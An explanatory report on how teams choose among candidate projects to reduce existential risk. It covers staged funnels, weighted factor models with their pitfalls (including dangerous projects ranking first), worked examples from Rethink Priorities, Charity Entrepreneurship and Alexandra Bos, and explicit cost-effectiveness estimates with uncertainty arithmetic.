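# Choosing between candidate projects for reducing existential risk

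## What prioritisation research is and what decision it serves

Prioritisation research means collecting proposals for new projects, dropping the weak ones with little effort, and comparing the rest before anyone commits people or money to them. The projects here aim to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone or damage humanity's prospects beyond recovery. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI are two commonly cited sources. There are far more proposals than the available people and funds could carry out.

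A small team usually has to choose one project to start from a few hundred ideas, with about 100 hours for research. In 2023, for example, three researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement (people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good), spent about 100 hours on some 300 ideas. Split evenly, that is 20 minutes an idea, enough to read a summary and run a few searches. *Our Research Process 2019/2020*, the work plan of Charity Entrepreneurship, a British charity that helps people found new charities, allowed 80 hours for each in-depth report. One such report would take most of the team's time, so the team has to decide which ideas to research while it still knows very little about any of them.

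A programme that prepares university students for careers in AI policy, for example as legislative staff or civil servants, is a candidate project as long as nobody has committed to carry it out. It sits on a longlist, which is the full set of candidates the team collected before dropping any. *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, Snodin's account of leading the Rethink Priorities team in 2023, describes a programme of this kind as the project that the team brought to the point of launch under outside founders.

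The quickest way to learn about a candidate is a desk check, an assessment made from reading, searching and simple arithmetic, without interviews or field work. For the student programme, a researcher would look up which fellowships already exist, whom they admit and what they cost per student. Rethink Priorities knew of several, including the Horizon Fellowship, and noted that most took people already some way into the field, which seemed to leave room for a scheme aimed at undergraduates. An expert interview is a conversation with someone who knows the field firsthand, and it can bring up objections that a search would miss. When the team published its list, one reader with knowledge of British policy work objected that there is little point in placing people in government unless they have some direction once there, and allies in think tanks and advocacy groups outside. Twenty minutes of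 searching would probably not have turned up this objection. The team replied that it had meant to supply context and skills as well as jobs.

A pilot is a small, time-limited version of a project, run to learn whether the full version is worthwhile. In 2022 Rethink Priorities piloted Condor Camp, a project to interest talented Brazilians in existential risk and related causes. The pilot brought 13 university students to a workshop in Cusco, Peru. Participants later founded a student group at the University of São Paulo and Brazil's first university group on AI safety.

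These checks are all meant to estimate counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. Suppose that 20 students finish the policy programme and 8 of them later work on AI policy. If 6 of the 8 would have done so anyway through other fellowships, the programme has added two careers in AI policy. It has added less if those two took posts that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled.

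### Causes, projects and applicants

Two related decisions are also called prioritisation, but the methods that suit them only partly apply to choosing between projects. One is the choice of a cause, a broad problem such as malaria, factory farming or AI risk. EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* describes it as the effort to find the most pressing problems and to compare work across them. *Strategic Cause Selection*, from Coefficient Giving, a large funder known until recently as Open Philanthropy, judges causes by their importance (how many they affect and how badly), their neglectedness (how little attention they get from others) and their tractability (whether more money would lead to progress). Public statistics are very useful for comparing causes. For example, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives roughly a hundred times the research funding, which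 is good evidence that tuberculosis is more neglected. No such statistic exists for the student programme, whose neglectedness depends on what three or four particular fellowships are planning for next year.

The other neighbouring decision is the choice among grant applicants. Here somebody has already committed to the work and wants money for it, so the funder can judge the person. Toner explains in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy did not extend its method for choosing causes to individual grants, because that would have been slow and unwieldy. It relied on a staff member who knew the field well. If an applicant was strong enough, the funder worried less about how strong the idea looked and took it mostly as a sign that the applicant could use more money. Having an applicant also makes it easier to test whether others would fund the work, because the funder can offer part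 of the sum and see whether anyone else pays the rest.

This report is about choosing a project within a cause, which lies between the two. The team has chosen the problem, but nobody has applied, so there is no founder to interview and no budget or track record to examine. The researcher has a paragraph describing the project and must imagine the organisation that might carry it out.

The line between prioritising causes and prioritising interventions is not sharp. In the discussion of *Doing Prioritization Better*, an essay on how effective altruists divide prioritisation work, a reader argued that splitting causes finely enough leaves single interventions. The essay's writers agreed that the distinction disappears at that extreme, but defended it as a difference in the kind of evidence available. A meaningful cost-effectiveness analysis is possible for a particular animal welfare campaign,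 but not for animal welfare as a whole.

The choice of project also depends on knowledge of the cause. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, reported that when his staff assessed proposals in unfamiliar areas, their opinions changed rapidly with each new piece of information. Even to get a basic sense of the Cochrane Collaboration, a medical evidence organisation they already knew well, they had to survey who else funded such work. He concluded that it is very hard to evaluate a project in isolation from its cause. This is a problem for a team of generalists whose longlist runs from pandemic shelters to AI policy, because most of its ideas fall in areas the team does not know well, where Karnofsky's staff trusted their own judgement least.

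### Why these projects are hard to compare

Nobody can observe whether a project has reduced existential risk. A charity that distributes bed nets can compare malaria deaths where it works with deaths elsewhere. But thirty years without an AI catastrophe would not show whether the student programme helped, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to learn from it. When Linch Zhang reviewed the first year of the team he led at Rethink Priorities, he listed "outputs and outcomes" and avoided the word "impact", because nearly all of any real impact would come later and require substantial further work. The student groups that came out of Condor Camp are outcomes in this sense, many steps away from any change in risk.

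In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines a broader version of the difficulty, the objection that effects on the very long-run future are so hard to predict that near-term considerations should mainly determine the value of what we do now. Some of this difficulty cancels out when we compare two projects that aim to prevent the same catastrophe, because the same future is at stake in both. We still have to estimate how much each project lowers the probability of the catastrophe, and we can't base that estimate on past frequency if the catastrophe has never happened.

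Intermediate steps give feedback, but slowly. A student who joins the policy programme at twenty may need a decade to reach a post with any influence over AI rules. Snodin found that AI projects tended to lack the short feedback loops that ordinary entrepreneurs rely on, which made business experience less useful in a founder. *CE: Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* (2023) describes how Charity Entrepreneurship tried to get round this problem by looking for projects that would both reduce catastrophic biological risks and produce measurable health benefits in the short run. The organisation's cost-effectiveness models counted lives saved over the next 50 years, on the reasoning that whatever saves many lives from pandemics probably also guards against the worst ones.

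The search only half succeeded. It recommended two ideas, and only one, academic guidelines to limit dangerous dual-use research, was justified more by catastrophic risk. The other, advocacy for new ways of paying for antibiotics, was justified more by near-term health. The stand-in measure is also open to doubt. One reader argued that the falling cost of gene synthesis, which could give many more people access to biological weapons, was a far larger danger than the other biological risks, and the team replied that it had not looked into this. A measure that draws on past outbreaks will tend to miss such a threat.

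Some projects can also do harm, so their value can be negative. Rethink Priorities warned that a badly run effort to build up the AI policy field could spread harmful ideas or damage the reputation of people working on AI safety. It also thought that lending engineers to safety researchers might accidentally speed up AI capabilities, and that extra participants could make coordination between AI companies harder. A clumsy first attempt may put off officials or academics whom a better one would need later. Two equally promising candidates can therefore differ greatly in expected value, and much of the difference depends on who runs them, which nobody knows at the longlist stage.

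Secrecy also makes projects harder to compare. Rethink Priorities left some of the ideas it considered most promising off its public list because they were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky. It saw a danger even in tracking who could build biological weapons, since publicity might spread the idea that such weapons are getting cheaper. This caution is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check the top of the ranking. They may not see the ideas that ranked low either. A reader of Rethink Priorities' 2022 review pointed out that if a team publishes only the investigations that went well, everyone else sees a skewed sample. Zhang agreed, and said the team would probably share the topics of unpublished investigations by default.

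### Where the practice came from

The practice of investigating many options briefly and a few at length came into this field from charity evaluation. GiveWell first looked for the best charities, then for the best projects and, by 2013, for the best causes. Karnofsky planned many "shallow" investigations of about 20 hours each and a smaller number lasting about three months. Each would cover what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who else is working on it. GiveWell lists AI, biosecurity, near-Earth asteroids and geomagnetic storms among the subjects of its shallow investigations. This research was for a funder that intended to hire specialists once it had picked a field, so it did not need to name a project for someone to start.

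Charity Entrepreneurship used the method for that purpose. In 2016 four full-time staff spent six months on research that led to one new charity, Charity Science Health, and helped a second, Fortify Health, to start. Charity Entrepreneurship then announced yearly research rounds and a two-month incubation programme, to run for the first time in summer 2019. Incubation means helping a new organisation to start by supplying an idea, founders, training or seed money. The argument for research was that most founders take the first opportunity they see, while a team can compare hundreds. The founder who wrote the announcement also applied counterfactual reasoning to his own choice of work. A charity needs three to eight years before it can run without its founders, and in that time an incubator launching two or three charities a year would produce between 6 and 24. He did not believe he was that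 many times better than the people he would train. This reasoning assumes that few of them would have founded something comparable without help. He admitted that some would have, but cited Fortify Health, whose founders thought they would not have started without his mentoring and first funding.

In its 2022 round, Charity Entrepreneurship applied the method to health security, a cause that borders on existential risk. It believed this was the first published systematic ranking of projects against any existential risk, though it invited correction. It doubted that it would take up another such cause soon, because it wanted to see how the resulting charities fared. Its rounds continue, and the notice for the *Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program (September 2026 / February 2027)* lists global health, mental health and animal welfare as its causes.

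In early 2022, Rethink Priorities set up a team under Zhang to find "megaprojects", projects that could usefully spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reducing existential risk. According to Rethink Priorities, the team gathered a few hundred ideas and cut them to just over 100 by removing duplicates and proposals that were vague, weak or hard to expand. It then scored the rest in a weighted factor model, rating each idea on impact at scale, tractability, downside risk, cost and the team's own comparative advantage, and adding up the ratings using fixed weights. Ideas that scored well, or on which the scorers disagreed, could go on to a "speedrun" of about ten hours. The team had planned 20 speedruns and had finished 13 when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had been a major source of money for work of this kind.

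Zhang estimated that, with the fall in technology shares, the funds available to effective altruists had halved twice within the year. He had promoted pandemic shelters for years and had looked for someone to lead the work. He now judged that building them fell below the funding bar, the value per dollar of the least valuable grant a funder would still make, partly because money was scarcer and partly because he expected advanced AI sooner. Both reasons were unrelated to how well a shelter works. The team had also been drifting towards smaller projects before the collapse, because it found good ones more easily. Snodin (2023), which set out the team's next strategy, remarked that most of the ideas it had liked best "were not really 'mega'". The team dropped its focus on megaprojects but still aimed to find projects and help founders start them.

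People who have done prioritisation research hold three different views of how to do it. The first is that a team should score many ideas quickly on common criteria and investigate only the few that do well. The second is that a team should explicitly estimate each project's value and write down the assumptions so that others can dispute them. The third is that a team should start from capable founders and from insiders who already know what their field lacks, rather than from a long list of ideas. These views differ on which checks to run first, what to compare a project with, how far anyone can trust an early judgement, and how much research to do before trying something.

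## The case for scoring many ideas and investigating few

People who score many ideas before investigating any argue that the first idea someone thinks of is rarely the best. Projects within a single cause seem to differ enormously in value. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* (2023) cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the best interventions in an area are about 10 times as effective as the average one, and perhaps 100 times. Todd also thought that using data to choose, rather than picking at random, might multiply someone's impact by three to ten. A successful charity may run for many years, so a few months of initial research are worthwhile if they lead its founders to an idea several times better.

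Studying every idea in depth would take too long. Charity Entrepreneurship allowed 80 hours for an in-depth report. At that rate, 300 ideas would take 24,000 hours, or roughly 13 years of one person's full-time work. Researchers can avoid this with a staged funnel, dropping some candidates in each round and spending more time on each of those left.

Even crude scoring can help a team choose better projects. Suppose a team has 300 ideas, of which 10 are outstanding and worth 10 units each, while the other 290 are worth 1 unit each. An idea picked at random is worth 1.3 units on average. Now suppose the team scores the ideas quickly, and so poorly that only half of the outstanding ones reach the top 30. Those 30 contain 5 outstanding ideas and 25 ordinary ones, so a random pick from them is worth 2.5 units on average. Scoring has nearly doubled the expected value of a pick before any serious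 research on the 30, even though it missed half of the best ideas.

A false rejection means dropping a candidate that is better than the one chosen. In this example, losing five of the ten outstanding ideas does no harm if the team chooses one of the other five, because all ten are equally good. The funnel is much riskier when outstanding ideas are very rare. If the list had held only one, the same scoring would have had a 50% chance of rejecting it.

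The other main argument is that written criteria let people correct each other's reasoning. If a founder gives a project 8 out of 10 for tractability, critics can question that score more easily than a general feeling that the project is promising. Ambitious Impact (formerly Charity Entrepreneurship) trains researchers to state their sources, their confidence and what influenced them most, so that readers can trust or criticise the conclusion.

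Readers did this with the 2022 health security research. The team had modelled a campaign for the PASTEUR Act, a US bill meant to reward companies for developing new antibiotics. One estimate put the bill's chance of passing at 7.5% without a campaign and 20% with one; an alternative estimate put it at 10% and 17.5%. A reader who went through the spreadsheet thought these increases were too large and cited a study in which lobbying had an average effect of 0.05 percentage points. The researcher behind the alternative estimate replied that the increase was guesswork, based on experience and case studies mostly from outside the US. But the reader had also calculated that, on the team's other assumptions, the campaign would still be good value if it raised the chance by only 0.03 percentage points, so the recommendation did not depend on the disputed increases.

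This kind of correction requires readers to see the reasons as well as the scores. Charity Entrepreneurship removed several columns of notes from the public version of its list, so outsiders could see that an idea had scored badly but not always why.

### How a weighted factor model works

In the early rounds, most teams that use a funnel rely on a weighted factor model, like the one Rethink Priorities used in 2022. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model*, part of the guidance for its 2019/2020 research, explains how to build one.

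The team first chooses criteria, usually three to twelve. Charity Entrepreneurship had four main ones: the strength of the idea, how hard it would be to carry out, what would limit its growth, and its side effects. Each criterion had questions that researchers asked about every idea, such as whether strong charities already did the work and how rare the necessary skills were. The team then gives each criterion a weight before scoring anything, so that nobody can adjust the weights to favour an idea they like.

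Next, researchers score each idea on each criterion. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ and the weights w₁ to wₙ, and the weights add up to 1, then the idea's total is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Some scores come from data, such as how many people have measles, and others from judgement, such as how feasible founding a charity in India would be. Charity Entrepreneurship converted both into z-scores, the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the list's average.

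Z-scores also keep a criterion from dominating the ranking just because its scores vary more. Suppose impact and tractability each have a weight of 0.5, and a scorer gives impact scores ranging from 2 to 9 but gives every idea a 4 or a 5 for tractability. Impact can then change an idea's total by 3.5 points and tractability by only 0.5, so impact almost decides the ranking by itself despite the equal weights. Z-scores give both criteria the same spread, but they also make every score depend on which other ideas are on the list, so adding or removing ideas can change the ranking.

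Several people should score the ideas separately before discussing them, so that one confident colleague does not sway the rest. The team can then learn from where the scores differ. Snodin reports that after Rethink Priorities scored its ideas in 2022, it grouped them by their average rank and by the variance between the scorers' ranks. Suppose three scorers rank one idea 5th, 6th and 7th, and another 1st, 2nd and 15th. Both have an average rank of 6, but the variance is 0.7 for the first and about 41 for the second. The scorers agree that the first idea is fairly good. With the second, somebody has either spotted a serious flaw or misunderstood the proposal, and an hour of discussion might reveal which.

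The choice of criteria depends partly on who is choosing. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* gives a later set of criteria, which replaces two of the five from 2022, tractability and comparative advantage, with neglectedness and "pilotability", meaning how easily someone could try the project on a small scale. The change makes sense for a team that had begun to hand its projects to outside founders. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation in AI, and its *Assessment Criteria* for grant proposals also include impact, tractability and neglectedness. But its tractability criterion covers whether the applicants are able to do the work, which a team cannot judge when it is scoring ideas that have no founders yet.

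Each score has a maximum, so no single factor can dominate the total. Charity Entrepreneurship calls this "sandboxing". A claim that a project might help a billion people, even if it is a guess, can outweigh everything else in a calculation that multiplies its inputs, but it adds a few points at most in a table where the top score is 10.

Because scores are capped, an ordinary scale from 1 to 10 also can't show when the best project does 100 times as much good as the average one. This matters because the argument for searching widely depends on a few projects being far better than the rest. The model is therefore more useful for separating plausible ideas from weak ones than for choosing among the top candidates, where a gap of half a point could represent almost any difference in value. A team could instead let each extra point represent a doubling of the quantity being scored. Adding scores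 would then be equivalent to multiplying those quantities, and the table would become a rough cost-effectiveness estimate.

Charity Entrepreneurship used the weighted factor model as its main method one year and made it one of four the next, alongside cost-effectiveness analysis, expert views and the researchers' own informed judgement. It expected the model to count for between a quarter and a half of the final decision. One reason for limiting the model's role was that fixed weights can give a lot of influence to a factor that matters in general but hardly matters for a particular idea. Another was that a table of numbers can make opinions look like measurements.

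### When a dangerous project comes first

Adding up scores can put a dangerous project at the top. Suppose a team weights impact at 0.4 and tractability, cost and safety from harm at 0.2 each. Higher scores are better on every criterion, so a cheap project scores high on cost and a dangerous one scores low on safety.

| Project | Impact (0.4) | Tractability (0.2) | Cost (0.2) | Safety from harm (0.2) | Total |
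|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Y | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6.8 |

X gets 3.6 + 1.6 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 7.0, and Y gets 2.4 + 1.4 + 1.4 + 1.6 = 6.8. X ranks higher despite having the lowest possible safety score. X might be a watchdog that exposes unsafe biology laboratories and, in doing so, publicises how to make a dangerous pathogen.

Adding up a project's scores lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. This makes sense for cost and tractability, because an expensive project can be worth the money if it is very likely to succeed, but not when a low score means that the project might help cause the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

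Giving safety more weight helps only a little. If its weight rises to 0.25 and the others shrink in proportion, Y beats X by 6.9 to 6.6. But a project with the same 1 for safety and 10s for everything else would get 7.75 and beat both. The team could instead raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, which lowers the total much more when one score is very low. X then falls to 5.5 while Y stays at about 6.8. But this method also lowers the total sharply for a very low cost score, which high scores elsewhere could reasonably offset.

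The simplest remedy is a veto on certain criteria, so that a project scoring below 3 for safety, say, is dropped whatever its total. Severe harm is the clearest case for a veto, and illegality is another. However, a two-minute judgement of danger is no more reliable than any other two-minute judgement. A careful team would ask someone who knows the field about a very low score, and would reject the project only if that person agreed.

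Rethink Priorities ended up doing something close to this. Downside risk was one of the criteria in its 2022 sum, but in 2023 a researcher also removed sensitive projects by hand before Rethink Priorities published its list. For some of the remaining projects, including coordination between AI labs, a biolab watchdog and advocacy against collecting unknown viruses from the wild, the team wrote that it would encourage only a small number of well-placed people to try, a condition that no total score can express.

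Other organisations compare ideas without adding up scores. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* lists five targets in order of priority. The first is that an idea must be substantially better than a benchmark, which for global health policy meant five times as cost-effective as top charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. Researchers then consider, in order, the quality of the evidence, the ways a new charity could fail, the variety of the recommended ideas and the highest expected value. On Think Tanks' *From instinct to systematic prioritisation* describes a one-to-three-hour workshop in which a small group of experts chooses policies to advocate, eliminating options at the first step. The experts also consider how someone might misuse each policy, which the paper describes as especially important for biosecurity.

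Averages can also undervalue a project that is exceptional in one respect. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, applies the same criteria to every proposal but expects proposals to "spike" against them (*Project review and selection process*). A proposal with two 10s and two 4s has the same average as one with four 7s, and a funder looking for breakthroughs may well prefer the first. A team can therefore score projects on each criterion without choosing by the average.

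### Where the hours went in three real searches

In its 2023 round, Rethink Priorities got roughly four-fifths of its 300 or so ideas from people outside the team. Three researchers each spent about two minutes per idea scoring it in a weighted factor model, for a total of 30 hours. One or two trusted people from the relevant fields then looked through the top ideas and picked out any that seemed especially strong or weak. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, or 15 hours in total, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The other 55 or so of the team's 100 hours presumably went to collecting ideas, talking to experts, checking and writing.

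The result was a public list of 20 projects. The team tentatively preferred five: better information security at leading AI labs, coordination between those labs, building up the AI policy field, helping researchers move from AI capabilities to safety, and finding buyers for biodefence technology. The team had spent no more than about an hour on any of the 20.

Rethink Priorities estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of research, roughly the rate in its previous round, in late 2022. At that rate, it would expect to drop 8 of the 20 ideas. If the chances were independent, all five favourites would survive only about 8% of the time. Doing this extra research on all 20 ideas would have taken 100 to 200 hours, at least as long as the entire exercise up to that point.

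We can't judge whether the two-minute scores were useful from the 40% figure alone. We would also need to know what share of the rejected ideas would have survived the same 5 to 10 hours of study. If that share is also about 60%, the scoring probably added little, but if it is 10%, the scoring was very useful for the little time it took. The team expected that some of the ideas it left out were much better than it had realised, but did not estimate how many. It could have made a rough estimate by studying ten rejected ideas picked at random, which would have taken 50 to 100 hours.

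The ranking also depended partly on the researchers' assumption that AI accounts for a large majority of all existential risk, which no amount of scoring would test. They warned that this had skewed the list heavily towards AI. Three scorers who share an assumption will agree whether or not it is true, so low variance between their scores is weaker evidence than it looks.

Charity Entrepreneurship went much deeper in its 2022 health security round. It started with about 150 interventions and 30 technologies, shortlisted six ideas, and recommended two of them, the dual-use research guidelines and the antibiotics campaign. The team was excited about a third, developing rapid tests and protective equipment, but was not sure that Charity Entrepreneurship was the right organisation to start the work. The other three were advocacy for investment in biosecurity technology, advocacy against deforestation,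 and modelling what drives antimicrobial resistance. All had done well in earlier rounds, and the team rejected them only after writing a full report on each. Half of the shortlist therefore failed at the stage that took the most work, close to the rate Rethink Priorities expected.

*Our Research Process 2023-2024* gives the hours for each stage. The team spends about 50 hours collecting 150 to 400 ideas, then 120 hours cutting them to about 50. It looks for facts that would eliminate whole groups of ideas at once, and two researchers independently rate each idea in 2 to 12 minutes. The team then spends another 130 hours cutting the list to about 15. At this stage, each idea gets 40 minutes on the strength of the evidence, 30 minutes of rough cost-effectiveness modelling, and 15 minutes in a weighted factor model of "paths to failure", in which each team member scores how likely the idea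 is to fail as a charity.

In the next 150 hours, the researchers interview at least one expert about each surviving idea. They also identify one to six considerations that could rule it out and spend an hour and a half on each. This leaves about 10 ideas. They then spend a total of 700 to 900 hours, more than 60% of the project's time, on the last 5 to 10.

Alexandra Bos used a smaller funnel to decide what organisation to found. She cut about 85 ideas to 10 with a weighted factor model, then to 3, and then to the one that became Catalyze, a non-profit that builds up the AI safety field. For a list of this length, she recommends spending one to four minutes on each idea. To check her ratings of the top 30, she asked four people who knew both her and the relevant fields which ratings they would change. She then spent four to six hours on each of the ten, looking mainly at the quality of the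 evidence and the most likely reasons for failure, and another 15 to 20 hours on each of the last three. She left impact out of the total in her refined table because she did not think she could quantify it accurately, and wrote about it in her reports instead.

| | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Charity Entrepreneurship, usual process | Bos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas collected | about 300 | 150–400 | about 85 |
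| First scoring | 30 hours | 120 hours | 1.5–6 hours |
| Middle rounds | 15 hours on 30 ideas | 280 hours on about 50, then about 15 | 40–60 hours on 10 ideas |
| Deepest round | none | 700–900 hours on 5–10 ideas | 45–60 hours on 3 ideas |
| Result | 20 ideas published | 2–4 ideas recommended | 1 idea chosen |

Bos and Rethink Priorities spent similar amounts of time. Excluding idea collection and conversations, Bos spent about 85 to 125 hours, at least 95% of it on ten ideas. She needed one project for herself, so she could score her own motivation and fit, and she had no use for a ranking of the other 75. Rethink Priorities wanted a list that other people could use and that would help it pick projects to research further and perhaps incubate. Its process stopped at about the depth that Charity Entrepreneurship reaches while it is still considering 50 ideas. A founder who reads the published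 list as recommendations would be treating an intermediate result as a final one, and the team itself advised more research on any project before founding something.

The two searches also produced related ideas. The 2023 list included support for independent researchers and named Catalyze, then looking for funding, as one of the projects already in that area. This is only weak evidence for either funnel, since both probably drew on the same small community for ideas and advice.

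### What Ambitious Impact has changed

Ambitious Impact, which still uses the name Charity Entrepreneurship for its incubation programme, has revised its research methods many times. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report* describes a 2020 round that began with more than 1,000 ideas in four cause areas and used four methods to cut them to about a hundred. Each remaining idea then got two hours and only one method: a weighted factor model for animal welfare, cost-effectiveness analysis for mental health, expert views for family planning and informed judgement for health policy. Charity Entrepreneurship doubted that spending half an hour on each of the four methods would have changed the results of the first sort much. By 2023, its written process mentioned weighted factor models for two narrower tasks, finding paths to failure and choosing countries to work in.

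Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research*, which lists ideas to launch in September 2026, still describes a funnel in which researchers examine ideas in increasingly deep rounds and advance those they cannot discredit, until three to five are left. But an idea no longer has to start at the top of the funnel. Ambitious Impact now also considers ideas that trusted collaborators recommend or applicants to its programme bring, and it judges all ideas on the same criteria. This answers one obvious complaint about funnels, that a good idea missed in the brainstorming session has no other way in. It also draws on some of what founders and insiders know.

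In June the organisation also announced a site with its guidance on prioritisation and cost-effectiveness, its current views on questions such as how to value education, and all the material from its research training programme, which has closed (Fairless, Murar and Cox, 2026, *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*). Outsiders can now check the general rules, but to check a particular ranking they would also need the scores and notes for the rejected ideas.

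When Ambitious Impact estimated how much suffering an animal charity prevents, it used fixed ratios to convert different intensities of pain into one unit. In April 2026 it decided to give priority to results that keep the intensities separate, because it was very unsure of the ratios. A reader of the June announcement calculated that the ratios made 16 hours of "hurtful" pain as bad as 20 minutes of severe burns or extreme torture. He thought practically everyone would prefer the 16 hours. Fairless replied that the team had found it difficult to agree on satisfactory ratios. The weights in a weighted factor model are similarly hard to justify, since few people could say why impact should count exactly twice as much as cost. A team can at least show the separate scores beside the total.

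In May, Ambitious Impact published a new way of classifying charities. It had tended to use simple divisions, such as human versus animal projects, but different kinds of organisation have different timelines, milestones and risks. It warns funders that holding all charities to the same standards can be counterproductive. This is hard to reconcile with the main attraction of a weighted factor model, which is that a team asks the same questions about every idea. The team could group similar projects and score them within each group, but it would still need another way to compare the winners of different groups.

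Common standards are also hard to apply consistently. A reader who went through eleven of the organisation's cost-effectiveness analyses, one from 2022 and the rest from 2024, found that researchers had constructed the "probability of success" in three different ways. Two projects that each have a 30% chance of success are not comparable if the figure means different things in their spreadsheets. A tractability score of 7 can have the same problem. The reader could find the inconsistency only because the organisation had published its analyses.

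### Whether ranking works when data are scarce

A sceptic may accept all of this for malaria or road safety but doubt that it works for existential risk. Todd, whose estimates support searching widely, suggested that prioritising probably helps only in areas with at least a fair amount of data. Health security has much less data than global health, and AI risk has less still. The sceptic would argue that if every score is a guess, a carefully weighted total is still a guess.

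Charity Entrepreneurship discussed this objection after its 2022 round and described three ways it had tried to deal with it. It looked for ideas supported by several kinds of evidence, including records of past pandemics, case studies of similar projects, forecasts and theoretical arguments. It consulted more experts than usual, at more stages, and included people from government and from outside effective altruism. It also worked from the top down, mapping the possible routes to preventing a pandemic and looking for gaps and for ideas that would help along several routes.

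These measures are sensible, but they help more when the sources are independent. Case studies and records of past pandemics can contradict a researcher's theory, but forecasters and experts may repeat it if they have read the same arguments. Everyone can also overlook the same thing, as the team did when it left out the falling cost of gene synthesis.

The researcher who wrote up the round thought the team had prioritised fairly successfully despite the lack of data, and was somewhat more confident about the ranking of interventions, where the organisation had experience, than about the ranking of technologies. But the researcher conceded that a sense of success is not strong evidence and could not support an estimate of how much value the exercise had added. Charity Entrepreneurship's reply to the sceptic therefore rests on its researchers' own impression of their work. They would probably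 have had much the same impression if the ranking had been no better than chance, because a long and orderly process tends to leave people confident in its result.

Every method of choosing has to work with the same scarce data, so the objection does not show that a team should choose without a funnel. A founder who takes the first appealing idea is also guessing, and hasn't compared it with any others. Scarce data do weaken the case for fine distinctions. Even a team that knows little about a field can often tell within a few minutes that a proposal duplicates an existing programme or depends on a law that will never pass, but it has much less reason to believe that the third-ranked idea is better than the ninth.

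## The case for estimating each project's value explicitly

Some researchers prefer to estimate directly how much good each project does per dollar, on a scale with no maximum. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a 2023 paper written for the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, compared four programmes that introduce students to AI safety. It put a stipend scheme for undergraduates at 340 units of research per million dollars and a fellowship for high-school students at 4.7. Someone scoring both out of ten might have given them an 8 and a 5. The estimates may be wrong, but they show a difference of about 70-fold, and a sceptic can check which step produced it.

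The team first has to choose a unit. Rethink Priorities (2024) recommended one that covers as many projects as possible without controversial conversions. The Center's unit counted only technical research, so a programme that prepares students for policy careers would be worth nothing in it. The basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk, is a more general unit.

### From the size of the risk to value per dollar

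The usual estimate is a chain of factors:

value per dollar = (size of the risk × share of it the project could affect × chance of success × reduction if successful × counterfactual share) ÷ cost

The counterfactual share is the fraction of the benefit that would not have happened without the project. Suppose a new organisation would spend $5 million helping AI developers protect their models from theft. The figures below are invented. The estimator thinks each 90% range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

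| Factor | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI | 3% | 1–10% |
| Share of that risk involving stolen models | 10% | 3–30% |
| Chance that developers adopt the organisation's advice | 20% | 6–60% |
| Reduction in that share of the risk if they do | 0.3% | 0.1–1% |
| Counterfactual share | 25% | 8–80% |

The central estimates multiply to 0.00000045, or 0.0045 basis points. At that rate, a billion dollars would buy a reduction of 0.9 basis points. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck 2024) reported that surveyed researchers typically estimate an effective project's reduction at 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars, so this project would be unremarkable.

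A critic can dispute one factor and leave the others alone. Someone who thinks developers would soon hire equally good advisers anyway might cut the counterfactual share from 25% to 5%, which reduces the project's estimated value to a fifth of what it was. If the estimate were instead a tractability score of 7, the same critic could only argue for a lower score, such as 5.

The chain can't represent a project that does more harm than good, because all its factors are positive. Clatterbuck therefore divides a project's effect into the chance that it changes the risk at all, the chance that any change is for the better, and the size of the change in each direction. In one scenario, her colleague Laura Duffy gave a project a 20% chance of having an effect and a 55% chance that the effect would be good. If we ignore harm, the project's expected value is 0.2 × 0.55, or 11% of the value of a success.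 If a bad effect does as much harm as a good one does good, this falls to 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 2%. Duffy assumed that the harm would be smaller than the benefit. If it is half as large, the expected value is 6.5%.

### How uncertainty multiplies and cancels

Each range in the table is tenfold, but the range for the product is much wider. Suppose that the factors are independent and lognormal, which means that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. (This is only approximate for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.) Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the widths of independent ranges then combine through their squares. A tenfold range has a width of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so five of them give

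√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24, and 10^2.24 ≈ 170

The result therefore has a 90% range of about 170-fold. For the security project, the range is about 0.07 to 12 basis points per billion dollars, slightly wider than the range researchers give for effective projects in general. After estimating five factors, the team would know little more about this project than that it belongs to that category.

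With these ranges, the average is also 3.4 times the central estimate, or about 3 basis points per billion dollars, because a few very good outcomes pull it up. There is a 78% chance that the true value is below this average. A team that compares one project's average with another's central estimate will therefore overrate the first project relative to the second.

Calculating the range helps a team decide what to research next. Suppose one of the five factors had a thousandfold range and the others stayed at tenfold. The product would then have a range of about 4,000-fold. Learning one of the tenfold factors exactly would reduce this only to about 2,900-fold, while narrowing the widest factor to tenfold would reduce it to about 170-fold.

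Choosing between two projects is easier than valuing either one, because shared factors cancel. If two projects have five independent factors each, the ratio of their values depends on ten factors and has a range of 10^√10, or about 1,450-fold. If both projects address the theft of AI models, the size of the risk and the share of it involving theft are the same for both. That leaves six factors and narrows the range to 10^√6, or about 280-fold.

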